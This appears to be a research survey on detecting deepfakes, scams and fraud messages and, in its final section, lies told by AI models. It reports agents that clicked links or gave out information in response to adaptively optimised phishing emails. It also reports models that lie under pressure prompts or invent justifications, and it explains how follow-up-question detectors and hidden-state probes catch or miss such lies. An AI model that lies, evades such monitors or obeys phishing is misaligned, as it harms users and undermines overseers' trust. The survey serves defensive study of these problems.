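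The study also tested general-purpose AI models, including the then-recent GPT-5, which had an AUROC of 0.85 on the videos, higher than any of the commercial detectors. But Lin, Lin and colleagues note that such models can look up current information online. GPT-5 may have identified some of the fakes from reports about them rather than from traces in the files.

Blurring the political material or compressing it again changed AUROC by less than 10% for most of the academic detectors. Social media platforms had usually compressed the files already, so this result does not show that compression is harmless.

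A detector with a high AUROC can still perform badly if its threshold is poorly chosen. In the test by Deshmukh and colleagues, Hive's image detector had an AUROC of 0.90, but at its default threshold it caught only 30% of the fakes. It flagged none of the 21 real images, but with a sample that small, its actual false alarm rate could still be about 13%. Neural Defend's detector caught 99% of the fakes and wrongly flagged three of the 21 real images. Hive's customers could lower the threshold, but to choose a good one they would need labelled examples of the fakes they are likely to meet, and few users have any.

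Commercial audio detectors now do very well on clean recordings. Podonos keeps the answers to its *Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* private because vendors routinely report accuracy of about 99% on their own test sets. *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (Selvarajan, Verma and Singh, 2026) gives the benchmark's October 2026 results for 4,524 short English clips, half real and half from about 25 current speech generators. Neural Defend's two models each made three errors. Thirteen of the 28 systems reached 95% accuracy, compared with two of eight in May. Nine of the 11 systems that anyone can download scored between 48% and 63%, where guessing would score 50%.

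A vendor may detect fakes well in one medium and poorly in another. Reality Defender had the most accurate commercial image tool in the political test, but its audio detector flagged 54% of the real speech in the Podonos test as synthetic.

Selvarajan and colleagues work for Neural Defend, although Podonos did the scoring. Vendors now run their own detectors, submit the results, and see their scores before deciding whether to publish them, so poor scores may never appear. The real speech in the test comes from public collections that vendors could also have used for training. The test also leaves out the background music that people often add to deepfakes. Chandra and colleagues found that music lowered the accuracy of retrained audio detectors by 18%, mainly because the detectors missed more fakes.

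Detection accuracy also depends on the type of generator. The detector in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026) was 94.5% accurate overall but only about 84% accurate on speech from systems built on language models or diffusion.

### Detection during a call

On a live call, a warning is useful only if it arrives before the person being deceived acts. Ho, Khushu and Raza describe a 2026 Japanese case in which a job applicant apparently used AI to impersonate a real executive in a video interview. Analysts later found the older traces in the footage: problems at the hairline, misaligned eyes, and lips that did not match the sound. Their analysis came too late to matter, because the applicant had already withdrawn on learning that the job required attendance in person.

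Podonos measures speed by the real-time factor, which is processing time divided by the length of the recording. A detector with a factor above 1 falls further behind as a call goes on. Reality Defender's audio detector had a factor of 1.52, so it would take about 91 seconds to check one minute of speech. Most of the commercial systems were much faster, and Neural Defend reports a factor of 0.03 for its smaller model.

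Compression is a bigger obstacle. A traditional phone line carries only sounds between about 300 and 3,400 hertz, which removes any trace at higher frequencies. Podonos has prepared versions of its clips that imitate phone calls, but Selvarajan and colleagues say nobody has published results on them. The near-perfect scores therefore do not show how well the detectors work on phone calls.

Call software also removes background noise, and this processing can make real speech resemble generated speech. The detector tested by Zhu and colleagues flagged 82% of real recordings that speech-enhancement software had cleaned up. Its developers had trained it only on speech from a 2019 collection, so newer detectors may do better. But any detector that responds to signs of neural processing will always risk flagging real speech that has been enhanced.

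Running the detector on the recipient's device avoids sending a private call to another company. Biometric Update's *New deepfake detection product launches reflect expanding market* reports that the fraud-prevention company Scam.ai and the chipmaker Qualcomm planned to release such a program, Halo, in June 2026. Halo runs in the background on a computer and flags synthetic video during video calls. The companies' announcement describes what Halo is meant to do and is not evidence of how often it works.

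A live call also offers evidence that a saved clip lacks, because the detection software has access to what the caller's screen is showing. *DeepFake Detection in Dyadic Video Calls using Point of Gaze Tracking* (Kohler, Vijaykumar and Imtiaz, 2025) uses this information, along with an estimate of where on the screen the visible eyes are pointing, to help judge whether the face is real.

### Asking the caller to move

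A detection system can also prompt the caller to make a movement that generators handle badly, such as turning the head or covering part of the face. A prerecorded fake cannot follow a random instruction, and a live face swap may show visible errors as it copies the movement.

Firc and colleagues tested this idea in 108 video sessions with six volunteers, who appeared either as themselves or as someone else using one of two face-swap tools, DeepFaceLive and FaceFusion. In each session, the volunteer sat still for two seconds, then performed at least five random actions. The team used an existing detector that had not been trained on either tool. Its AUROC was 0.88 while people sat still and 0.99 when the researchers averaged its scores across the actions. Some of the gain may come from having more video to average.

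The full system, which also checked that callers completed each action in time, accepted two of 72 attacks and rejected four of 36 genuine users. Rejecting 11% of genuine users would be a serious nuisance for a bank's customers. The sample of six people, all from one broad ethnic group, is also too small to establish how the system would treat everyone else.

Turning or leaning the head appeared to help the detector most consistently, while smiling and other expressions made no clear difference. Covering the face had exposed earlier face swaps, but FaceFusion now has an optional mask that leaves a hand in front of the face untouched. With the mask on, the detector's AUROC was 0.84 when people covered their faces and 0.91 when they sat still. The team did not repeat the test with the mask off, so the mask may not fully explain the lower score.

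These results do not establish how long a challenge will remain useful. A challenge stops being useful once the tools attackers use can handle it, and a single software update can be enough. Firc and colleagues therefore recommend retesting challenges as the tools change. A more realistic picture does not make it easier to answer a question about shared knowledge, like the one that exposed an impersonator of a Ferrari executive.

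Response time is another clue. Genuine users typically took 3.1 seconds to complete an action, compared with 3.6 seconds for FaceFusion users and 4.0 seconds for DeepFaceLive users. Average delay alone gave an AUROC of 0.73. Attackers could respond faster with better hardware, and honest callers could be delayed by a poor connection.

### How detector builders respond

Developers increasingly accept that the old benchmarks are too easy. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) prioritizes tests on circulating and degraded material. It presents a detector designed to be updated regularly as generators change.

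Chandra and colleagues provide some support for this approach. They retrained the open-source detectors on 60% of their collection and tested them on the rest. The best video detector reached 75% accuracy and the best audio detector 86%, close to the best commercial results of 78% and 89%. Before retraining, two of the video detectors were on average 21% less accurate on videos that looked diffusion-generated than on other videos. Retraining reduced that gap to 5%. They suggest that commercial detectors may be more accurate mainly because they have better training data.

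Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Teffic-Audio*. They credit their speech detector's lead over earlier public systems to varied sources, balanced sampling and deliberately altered recordings rather than a more complex design.

Retraining works only when the new examples resemble the next attack. Chandra and colleagues trained and tested the detectors on material from the same year, so their experiment does not show how the detectors would handle the following year's generators. Podonos also found that some open-source detectors trained on newer academic datasets still scored near chance on commercial voice clones.

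Combining signals can make a detector less dependent on any one of them. When FaceFusion users covered their faces, the image gave weaker evidence than when they sat still, but the delays were the most revealing. A system that measures both image and delay can still get evidence from this test after attackers have fixed the visible error.

Builders can also present a score as one input to a human decision. A journalist who receives a suspicious clip can treat a high score as a reason to look for the original source. Someone on a call has less time and may not know what to do with "73% likely to be fake". Ho, Khushu and Raza would give that person an easy way to verify the request, such as a callback, instead of a confidence score. Help Net Security also recommends using detectors alongside procedural checks, noting that automated detection played no part in exposing the best-known frauds,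 including the one at Arup. Detectors can be less accurate in these uses, because a wrong score may lead to an unnecessary phone call but does not by itself block or approve a payment.

### Synthetic voices that deceive nobody

Even a perfect detector of synthetic voices would flag people who use them honestly. For example, a woman who has lost her speech might call her bank using an artificial copy of her old voice. If the bank blocked every flagged call, it would lock her out of her own account. Retraining would not fix this, because the detector would have correctly identified the voice as synthetic.

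Translation raises the same problem. Chandra and colleagues labelled a video real if someone had only dubbed it, but fake if AI had also changed the mouth to match the new words. A faithful translation of a speech can therefore count as fake.

The security company Bitdefender says its app RealCheck can distinguish malicious deepfakes from satire and entertainment. According to Biometric Update, the app examines both the recording and its transcript, and reports the likelihood of manipulation separately from signs of deceptive intent. If the claim is right, the app must rely heavily on what is said, because a scammer and an honest speaker can use the same voice generator.

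## Detecting false claims and fraud in a message or conversation

A fraud succeeds only if the victim does something, such as paying an invoice, typing in a password or installing an app. Filters can therefore examine what a message claims and asks for, whether a person or an AI wrote it. But an honest request and a fraudulent one can have identical wording, so filters also need evidence about the sender, the links and whether the claims are true.

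### The steps of a mail filter

An email provider usually runs several checks, starting with those that need little computation, such as sender authentication, which relies on three internet standards. SPF (Sender Policy Framework) lets the owner of a domain, such as a bank, publish a list of the servers that may send its mail, and the recipient's provider checks whether the message came from one of them. With DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail), the sending server signs the message cryptographically, and the provider checks the signature against a key published by the domain's owner. DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance) requires at least one of these checks to pass for the domain in the address the reader sees. It also lets the domain's owner ask providers to quarantine or reject mail that fails.

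Together, these standards can stop a stranger from sending mail from a bank's exact domain, but they do not establish that the sender is honest, or even that the sender's name is real. A fraudster who registers a lookalike domain can set up all three correctly. The email that Poldrack received in the name of David Epstein came from a Gmail account, so authentication could only have confirmed that it came from Gmail. A message from a hijacked account also passes, because it does come from the domain it claims.

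The provider then compares the links, attachments and sending servers with those seen in earlier attacks. It may distrust a newly registered domain, or open a linked page in an isolated browser to see whether it imitates a login page. Reputation checks work well against mass mailings because the first victims' reports protect everyone else, but they do little against tailored emails like those at TU Braunschweig.

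Filters also score the wording. A simple filter estimates how often each word appears in scams and in honest emails. Suppose "verify" appears in 20% of scam emails and 2% of honest ones, and "account" in 30% and 15%. The first word multiplies the odds of a scam by 10 and the second by 2. If the filter treats the words as independent, it multiplies the odds by 20 for an email that contains both. A fraudster can lower the score by using words an ordinary colleague would use, and rewriting the email that way takes almost no effort with a language model.

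The newest step is to have a language model read the message and judge the request itself. Adnan, Manjunath and Khare (2026), in *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory*, describe such a system for text messages and chats. It handles a single message in three stages:

- One model extracts any links, phone numbers and email addresses that lead back to the sender, along with any company the sender claims to represent.
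- A verifier searches the web for the company's official website and contact details, and compares them with those in the message.
- Another model reads the message with a summary of these findings and labels it phishing, spam or legitimate.

The verifier matters because a scam can combine a real company's name and a genuine link to its website with the scammer's own phone number. An earlier system, SmishX, passed its raw search results straight to the final model. It detected false contacts for famous companies but missed them for lesser-known ones. On 1,210 text messages, the added steps raised the detection rate for phishing from 91.3% to 100% and the share of legitimate messages correctly identified from 97.2% to 98.5%. Both systems used the same model, DeepSeek-V3.1, so the improvement came from checking the evidence better.

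Adnan and colleagues added ten of the 287 phishing messages because they contained phone numbers or email addresses, which favours a system designed to check such details. But the system also caught all 259 phishing messages whose original labels the team left unchanged. A more basic limit is that the verifier runs only when a message names a brand and gives a contact detail. It does not check a text that claims to come from the reader's daughter or a private landlord.

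Checking a link can also expose the person the filter is meant to protect. A phishing link may contain a code unique to its recipient, so opening it can show the sender that the address is active. Adnan and colleagues' system opens pages in its own browser and avoids sending the links to outside page-reading services, but it still sends company names and contact details to a search service.

### How well language models recognise scams

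Results for language models vary widely, largely because some collections of messages are much harder than others. In *Measuring and Evaluating the Performance of Generative AI Models for Scam Detection*, Topcuoglu, Akhavani and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 2,742 real samples. Many came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether something is a scam, and others came from image searches and paid volunteers who submitted their own messages. The researchers labelled 1,295 samples as scams, 645 as clean and 802 as uncertain.

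Llama 3.1 70B did best, getting 65% of labels correct after seeing ten labelled examples. Without examples, the best model was an OpenAI model from 2024, which caught 92% of the scams but recognised only 58% of the clean messages. The model could also answer "uncertain", so not all of the other 42% were wrongly called scams.

These figures are out of date as a measure of what AI can do, since all nine models came out in 2023 or 2024. Topcuoglu and colleagues labeled 29% of the samples "uncertain" because expert annotators could not settle them without further information, such as the sender's address or the page behind a link. Newer models may read the text better, but they still cannot recover an address that is missing from the screenshot.

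Adding outside evidence does not necessarily help either. When the researchers supplied a reputation service's verdict on each link, GPT-4 Turbo's detection rate for scams fell from 83% to 11%, and no model had its best result with these verdicts. Many scams contain no suspicious link, and a model that relies on the verdict may overlook the request in the message. Adnan and colleagues noticed a milder form of this problem in their system, which often passed spam from well-known brands because the links and contacts were genuine.

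A general-purpose model classified unfamiliar scams more accurately than a small classifier did. After training on labelled samples, the small classifier, a 2018 language model called BERT, correctly labelled 59% of new samples from the same collection but only 39% of 59,991 samples held by a security company. Llama 3.1 70B, the general-purpose model, scored about 60% on both. Detectors of AI-written text also become less accurate when developers train them on one collection and use them on another.

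Two commercial models tested in *An LLM-based Chain-of-Response Counter-Scam System* (2026) differed more in false alarms than in missed scams. They identified scams with 97% and 87% accuracy. The less accurate one, a version of Google's Gemini, flagged 351 of 1,426 innocent messages, or about 25%, which is more than most people would tolerate from a filter. The other flagged 38, or under 3%.

### Filters on calls

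Phone companies can block numbers that have drawn many complaints or that suddenly place thousands of short calls. In some countries they also sign calls digitally so the receiving company can check whether the displayed number is genuine, but as with email, a genuine number can belong to a fraudster. Companies often publicise how many scam calls they have blocked, but this count is not a detection rate because it leaves out the scams that got through, and it doesn't separate out blocked calls that were innocent.

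*LLM-Assisted Authentication and Fraud Detection* (2026) describes a virtual assistant that answers calls from unknown numbers and talks with the caller to find out whether it is a person or a robocall. This can spare people many nuisance calls, but the assistant doesn't check what the caller wants, so a human fraudster could pass.

Eren, Cheung and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Audio-Based Detection of Turkish Phone Call Scams*, tested seven language models on 100 Turkish calls, some fraudulent and some harmless. The models did better with transcripts than with audio, perhaps because the signs of a scam are mainly in the words, or because these models process text better than audio. Automatic transcripts worked about as well as those corrected by a native speaker, which is encouraging for filters that have to work during a call.

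Korean police face scam calls that are unusually hard to filter, in which a fraudster poses as a prosecutor and accuses the victim of involvement in a crime. For *ScriptMind* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), researchers cut 571 such calls into thousands of partial conversations and added an equal number of excerpts in which a real police officer issues a summons. Both kinds of caller speak with authority about a criminal case, so a filter cannot tell them apart by tone alone.

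| Model | Scam excerpts missed | Honest excerpts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | under 1% | about 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | under 1% | about 58% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | under 1% | about 66% |
| Small Korean model, trained on these calls | about 2% | about 2% |

Kim and colleagues report errors as a share of all excerpts. Half of the excerpts were honest, so the table doubles their figures to show errors as a share of the honest or scam excerpts. The three commercial models, all from 2024 or early 2025, missed almost no scams, but GPT-4o flagged about one honest excerpt in five and the other two flagged more than half. The small model has about 11 billion parameters and can run on a closed network, so no outside company receives the calls. But it was trained for one scenario, and the test does not show how it would handle callers posing as a grandchild or a bank.

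A correct warning helps only if the person on the phone believes it. Kim and colleagues had 98 volunteers listen to a fake prosecutor's call in five stages and rate their suspicion after each. Some got no warning, some got one warning when the caller asked about their finances, and some got a running prediction of what a scammer would say next. After the last stage, average suspicion was 4.4 with no warning, 5.6 with one warning and 5.7 with the predictions.

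The predictions therefore ended up only slightly more effective than the single warning, although they also applied in the earlier stages. The volunteers knew in advance that the call might be a scam and were suspicious from the start. A frightened person who believes the caller may react differently. Kim and colleagues also point out that a real scammer can counter a warning with forged court documents.

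### When an AI agent reads the mail

Some people let an AI agent sort and answer their email, which makes the agent both the filter and a possible victim of phishing. *AgentPhishing* (Tan, Li and Zhao, 2026) tested agents in this position. Each agent saw an email's sender, subject, text and links, and chose what to do. A phishing email counted as caught if the agent reported, archived or ignored it, or unsubscribed. The agent counted as complying if it clicked a link, provided information or drafted an unsafe reply. A harmless reply counted as neither catching the email nor complying with it.

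Six agents, built on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Grok 4.20, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.7-Plus, detected every phishing email from public collections and complied with none. Some of those emails are about 20 years old and may have been in the models' training data.

Tan and colleagues then had an AI system write new phishing emails and adjust its approach based on each agent's responses. In 180 tests with these emails, the six agents missed the fraud in 51 and complied in 21. The Qwen and Kimi agents did worst. The agents using GPT-5.4 and Grok missed many emails but complied less often, so an agent can fail to recognise a fraud without complying with it. Results for Gemini and Claude Sonnet 5 changed little.

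The researchers then produced a shared set of emails meant to work against any agent and tested it on nine agents they had not used in the optimisation. Four of the nine detected fewer than 10% of these emails and complied with more than 45%. The other five largely resisted both these emails and the ones optimised for the original six agents. The model an agent used mattered more than which agent the attacker had optimised the emails against.

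Claude Sonnet 5 caught every email optimised against any of the six agents, including itself, and never complied. The study's combined score also falls when an agent sets aside honest mail, and Sonnet 5's average score implies that roughly a third of the emails it set aside were honest. These were not necessarily mistakes, since archiving an honest email is often sensible. But an agent that archives a lot of mail will score well on detection even if it has not recognised the fraud.

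The emails were synthetic, each agent saw them one at a time, and nobody carried out the actions the agents chose. Judging by the reported rates, each batch probably had about a dozen phishing emails, so a single email could move a rate by around eight percentage points. That is far too little to explain the gap between catching everything and catching under 10%. A perfect score on old phishing emails is therefore weak evidence about how an agent will treat new ones, especially from an attacker who adapts.

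Another safeguard checks whether a request fits the task the user gave the agent. *When Bots Take the Bait* (Wu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports that such a check reduced successful deception of web-browsing agents by up to 78.1% on average.

### Checking claims and adding context

A filter can check whether the claims behind a request are true instead of judging the request itself. An automated claim checker picks out factual statements, searches for evidence on each, and compares each statement with the evidence. This can expose a message that offers a nonexistent government grant or falsely says a celebrity endorsed an investment. It works only if someone has published the relevant facts.

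This kind of check misses statements that are true but misleading. Tarsney gives the example of a carmaker that advertises a safety award but leaves out that a competitor won one from a more credible organisation. A politician might also say that "some people may have to pay higher taxes" under a plan that raises everyone's taxes.

Tarsney proposes building "defensive systems", AI systems that detect misleading statements by other AI systems and add the context readers need. Such a system could add the competitor's award to the carmaker's advertisement. In support, Tarsney cites work from 2022 in which language models found flaws in summaries, including summaries people had written to mislead. Those models had a great advantage, however, because the information missing from the summaries was in the original texts.

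To train a defensive system, developers could first measure what people conclude after a long inquiry, then reward the system for comments that move other readers towards the same conclusion. This would be expensive, but Tarsney argues that developers would need to do it only once for each generation of AI. More cheaply, people could investigate the statements themselves and rate how helpful the system's comments were. With either method, the system would have to stop making up facts, and the public would need good reason to believe that its training was politically neutral. Governments could require these comments by law, companies could adopt them as a standard, or charities could offer them as a browser plug-in.

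Adding context should help detect the omission by the bank's AI assistant that praised a fund's past returns but left out the risks, because the risks are in published documents. It cannot help when only the speaker knows the omitted fact. For instance, John could not have learned about Mary's date with Valentino from any public record.

Most frauds against individuals rest on private claims of this sort. A stranger writes, "I am your landlord, and my bank details have changed." No database of facts can settle whether this is true, and the real landlord could truthfully send the same sentence. Tarsney's standard can't distinguish the two cases either, because it counts only publicly available information. If public information doesn't show who lets the flat, a reader who had studied all of it would reach the same view whether the message was real or fake, so a system trained to that standard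 would treat both messages alike.

Defensive systems would also look for patterns across everything that a model or organisation sends out, which suits private claims better. A tenant cannot tell that the landlord has promised the same flat to forty other people, but a rental website that carries those conversations can.

Tarsney is fairly optimistic about defending against deception, because a liar has to keep the story consistent and counter what the listener would otherwise find out, whereas a truthful system only has to point to the evidence. Tarsney supports this by noting that most scams fool only a tiny fraction of their targets, though that is less reassuring when each attempt costs only a few cents.

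### "I am your landlord"

Rental fraud makes a good test of private claims, since honest landlords also ask strangers for deposits, documents and fees. Xu, Zafar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Detection*, wrote 300 conversations between a prospective tenant and a contact, 60 of them honest. The other 240 had one of four faults, with 60 conversations for each:

- the contact was not who they claimed to be, or had no authority to act for the company;
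- the contact might be genuine but had no control over the property on offer;
- nobody had provided enough evidence to check the claims;
- everything was genuine except the payment, upload or application route.

Five language models assessed each conversation at up to five points as it unfolded. Each time, a model chose whether the tenant should continue, verify something, heed a warning or stop, and named the suspected fault. The researchers counted anything other than "continue" as an intervention.

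| Model | Intervened in scams | Named the right fault when it first intervened, as a share of all scams | Intervened in honest cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.2% | 11.7% | 31.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 50.0% | 44.6% | 1.7% |
| GPT-4o | 55.4% | 34.2% | 20.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.3% | 81.3% | 1.7% |

Llama intervened in honest conversations more often than in fraudulent ones. It intervened in 17.5% of scams when the wording was neutral and 32.5% when the same scams used openly suspicious wording. Qwen never intervened, so its perfect record on honest cases doesn't show that it can tell them from fraud. Claude Sonnet 4.6 performed best by a wide margin, and all of its interventions came before the contact made the risky request.

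Even so, Claude named the wrong fault in 36 of its 231 interventions. Of these errors, 35 came from the 60 scams in which the contact had no control over the property. Claude intervened in 51 of those 60 and identified the fault in 16. All nine scams it missed were also of this type. In the other 180 scams, it intervened every time and named the right fault in all but one. GPT-4o intervened in 15 of the 60 property-control cases and never identified the fault.

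A warning that misidentifies the problem can lead a tenant to check the wrong thing. For example, a real employee of a letting agency might offer a flat that the agency does not manage. If the filter advises the tenant to confirm that the employee works there, the agency will confirm this, and the tenant may pay with more confidence than before. It would have been more useful for the filter to advise asking who controls the flat.

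The models also failed in the opposite way, reporting a problem without acting on it. When Xu and colleagues showed them complete transcripts, GPT-4.1 mini correctly identified a false identity in 31 of 60 cases but advised the tenant to continue in every one. GPT-4o found a fault in all 60 honest conversations and also advised continuing in all of them.

The benchmark probably makes private claims easier to check than they are in practice. Except in the cases built around missing evidence, each fraudulent conversation contained evidence of the fraud, and the contacts followed scripts that stayed the same even when a model's replies showed suspicion. A real tenant may have no record showing who controls the flat. However, four of the five models were old or small by the time the results appeared in August 2026, and newer ones may do better.

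### Why long frauds escape

A romance or investment scam can last for months without containing a message that is suspicious on its own. "My uncle taught me to trade" and "let's talk on WhatsApp" are ordinary things to say, and people in real relationships discuss money. The fraud lies in the order of the messages and the purpose behind them, so a filter that judges each message separately has little to detect. Safety filters designed to detect abuse flagged only harmless remarks in the romance-baiting dialogues described earlier.

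In *PreScam*, Sun, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied this progression in 11,573 scam conversations. They used language models to reconstruct the conversations from victims' reports to the Better Business Bureau, a North American consumer organisation. They divided each conversation into initial contact, engagement, and a final stage in which the scammer tries to extract money or information. The first contact, and sometimes the exchange after it, could look innocent.

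The researchers then tested whether software could detect when the final stage was about to begin. A rule that used only the number of turns so far scored 77.6 out of 100 on the benchmark's main ranking measure. BERT scored 83.4 after training on these conversations. Four general-purpose language models without such training, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast, scored between 63.3 and 69.9, below the turn-counting rule.

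With each method set to raise false alarms at 10% of the earlier turns, the first alert came on average only one to two turns before the final stage. The turns in these reconstructions are condensed, so that gap could represent hours or days in a real relationship. All the conversations were scams, so the test measured how well the methods timed their alerts, not how well they distinguished fraud from friendship. Sun and colleagues conclude that models detect individual signs of a scam more easily than they track how the manipulation builds up.

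Adnan and colleagues report a much better result on the separate task of recognising that a conversation is a scam. Their system keeps a running summary of who the sender claims to be, what they have promised and how the conversation has changed. It makes its first judgement after three messages, then checks every five messages while nothing seems wrong and every two when the threat looks high. The summary stays short, whereas rereading the whole conversation at each check would take more and more computation.

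In a test on 83 real conversations with romance fraudsters, which had a median length of 469 messages, the system flagged all 83, half of them by the sixth message. This is strong evidence that early messages sometimes give a scam away. The result may partly reflect the fraudsters' familiar disguises, since they posed as military officers, oil workers and celebrities. A scammer who claimed to be a local accountant would give the system fewer clues.

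A detection rate of 100% also means little without the false alarm rate on comparable honest conversations, and this collection contained none. On a second collection, the system caught 126 of 128 scams and wrongly flagged 4 of 150 honest conversations, or 2.7%. But 135 of the 150 were everyday dialogue from research collections, such as small talk and hotel bookings. Adnan and colleagues wrote the other 15 to resemble scams. A fairer test for romance fraud would include honest conversations between strangers who met online and fell in love.

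Longer conversations are also more likely to trigger a false alarm, because each check is another opportunity for one. The honest conversations had a median of eight messages, enough for two checks. A chat of 469 messages would get about 94 checks even if the system never became suspicious. If each check had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be about 2% in the short conversation and 61% in the long one. Real checks share a summary and so are not independent, which would probably make the increase smaller, but the 2.7% figure still does not apply to a long friendship.

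A filter can use the history of a conversation only if it has access to it, and scammers tend to move conversations between platforms. A dating site may see the first greetings before the scammer and victim switch to an encrypted messaging app, whose operator cannot read their messages. The victim's bank sees only a payment that the customer has approved.

In *The Imitation Game*, Yao, Xu and colleagues (2025) observed similar habits among sellers on Telegram. They had a language model pose as a customer and contact 53 accounts that advertised illicit video chats, a trade that criminals also use for fraud and blackmail. Some sellers sent the supposed customer to other apps. About 42% of the 62 payment details they gave were inside images, where a text-only filter would miss them.

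A filter on the victim's phone could follow a conversation from one app to the next, since the phone is often the only place the whole conversation passes through. Adnan and colleagues' system does not yet do this. In its test version, someone types the messages into a separate program, and its main language model has 671 billion parameters, far too many for a phone. The user would also have to share intimate messages with software that checks them for signs of deception, at a time when they may trust the sender more than the software.

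## Detecting that an AI model is itself lying

A fraud filter can judge a stranger only from the outside, but the developer of an AI model can check whether it is lying in ways that are impossible with a person. The developer can restart the conversation and ask again, record the model's internal activity as it answers, and read any reasoning it wrote beforehand. Researchers have built lie detectors using each of these methods. Most of these detectors are much better at catching lies that resemble their training examples than at catching other lies.

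### Telling a lie from an error

A false answer is a lie only if the model in some sense represents the truth and states something else. Researchers cannot directly observe what a model believes, so they infer it from how the model answers when it is not pressured to lie. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) does this with about 1,500 examples, each of which pairs a factual proposition with a "pressure prompt" that gives the model a reason to misstate it, such as a request for a press statement that the truth would undermine.

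After the model has answered under pressure, the researchers ask it three times, in neutral terms, about the same proposition, such as the true claim that the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. For yes-or-no propositions, they add two indirect questions. If the neutral answers conflict, they record that the model has no belief about the proposition. A second language model then reduces each answer to a position, and a program compares the positions.

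| Neutral answers | Answer under pressure | Honesty | Accuracy of belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 5% | Above 5% | Honest | Accurate |
| Above 5% | Not above 5% | Lie | Accurate |
| Not above 5% | Not above 5% | Honest | Inaccurate |
| Not above 5% | Above 5% | Lie | Inaccurate |

The last row is the case of Sartre's prisoner, who says something true while believing it false. Evasive answers do not count as lies. Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand and agreed with the automatic verdict on 86.4% of them.

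Comparing a model's answers can still mistake other things for lies. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected about 200,000 examples from open-weight models, whose internals anyone can download. When they had GPT-5 review the labels with full information about each case, about 25% changed. Some apparent lies were probably chance, because a model that is unsure may answer differently the second time whatever the prompt says. A model playing a company spokesman may also hold different beliefs in that role, or treat its words as a character's lines.

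In one experiment, a star marked the correct answer in every worked example, and the researchers then put the star next to a wrong answer. Models often chose the starred answer and justified it with plausible facts about the subject, without mentioning the star. These explanations may not be lies about the models' reasons, although they look like lies. The part of the process that writes the explanation may have no access to what caused the choice, in which case the model is making up a reason without intending to deceive.

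Labels can also mark true answers as lies. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) describes a dataset in which models instructed to lie failed to do so in 29% to 41% of the examples, depending on their size. One model told to deceive still answered, correctly, that beavers build lodges. Researchers who label by instruction alone would train their detector to classify such answers as lies.

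### Asking follow-up questions

Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *How to Catch an AI Liar*, tested whether a model that has just lied answers later questions differently. Their detector works in three steps:

- It asks the model a fixed yes-or-no question straight after the suspect statement and records the answer.
- It resets the conversation to the suspect statement and asks the next question, until it has answers to all 48.
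- A logistic regression, a simple kind of classifier, turns the answers into a probability that the statement was a lie.

None of the questions is about the statement itself. Some mention lying, such as "Does it sometimes feel good to lie?", and others ask about easy facts. A few have no right answer, such as a request to pick randomly between yes and no. Asking GPT-3.5 "Did you just lie?" was useless because it never admitted lying.

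The classifier gives each question a weight w and each answer a value x, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no:

z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₄₈x₄₈

probability of a lie = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose there were only three questions, with weights of 2, −1 and 1.5, and b were −1. The answers "yes, no, yes" would give z = 2.5 and a probability of 92%, while "no, yes, no" would give z = −2 and 12%. Pacchiardi and colleagues fitted the real weights to lies and honest answers that GPT-3.5 had been instructed to give. They collected 1,280 of each and kept 30% for testing.

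Without retraining, the detector separated lies from truths almost perfectly on new topics, with an AUROC above 0.99. It scored between 0.94 and 1.00 on four versions of GPT-3 trained to lie. In 52 role-playing scenarios that gave the model a motive to lie but no instruction to do so, such as selling a phone with a poor battery, the AUROC fell to 0.76. When models agreed with a user's mistaken opinion, it was 0.42, worse than guessing. Using the probabilities the model assigned to "yes" and "no", instead of the answers alone, raised this last score to 0.74.

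The detector seems to respond more to a model's readiness to lie than to the lie itself. Its scores closely tracked how likely the model was to lie in its next replies. It could therefore flag a model that had been told to lie but had not yet lied, and miss one that had lied but was then told to be truthful. When the researchers replaced an honest model's correct answers with wrong ones, the score stayed low, so the detector was not simply detecting falsehoods.

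### Reading internal activity

As a language model processes each word, its layers produce long lists of numbers called hidden states. A probe reads these numbers. A simple probe averages the hidden states from lies and from honest answers, then subtracts the honest average from the lying one. Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers, averaging (3, 1) for lies and (1, 2) for honest answers. The difference is (2, −1), so a new state of (2.5, 1) scores 2 × 2.5 − 1 × 1 = 4. The average lie scores 5 and the average honest answer scores 0, so the new state looks like a lie.

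Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, published the best-known probes in 2025. They tried several kinds of classifier on the model Llama 3.3 70B, and logistic regression did best, according to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026). They trained the probes on short factual statements, each paired with an instruction to be honest or to deceive, then tested them on lies that nobody had asked for, such as a simulated trader's concealment of insider trading.

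The probe scores a reply by averaging its output over all the words. The operator sets a threshold so that the probe flags only 1% of ordinary assistant replies. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that the probe then caught at least 96% of deceptive replies. But when Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) repeated the work at the UK's AI Security Institute for *Did you lie?*, they found an error in the published code that sets the threshold. With the error corrected, the probe caught 73.2% of deceptive replies, so it still picks up a real signal but misses more than a quarter of the lies.

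Cooney and colleagues also built the Did-You-Lie probe, which reads a model's hidden state as the model answers yes or no to a follow-up question about whether it lied in its last message. The probe can therefore detect a lie even when the model denies it. They trained it on conversations in which models named the country of a famous city, under instructions to be honest, to lie and then confess, or to lie and keep denying it.

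### Reading the written reasoning

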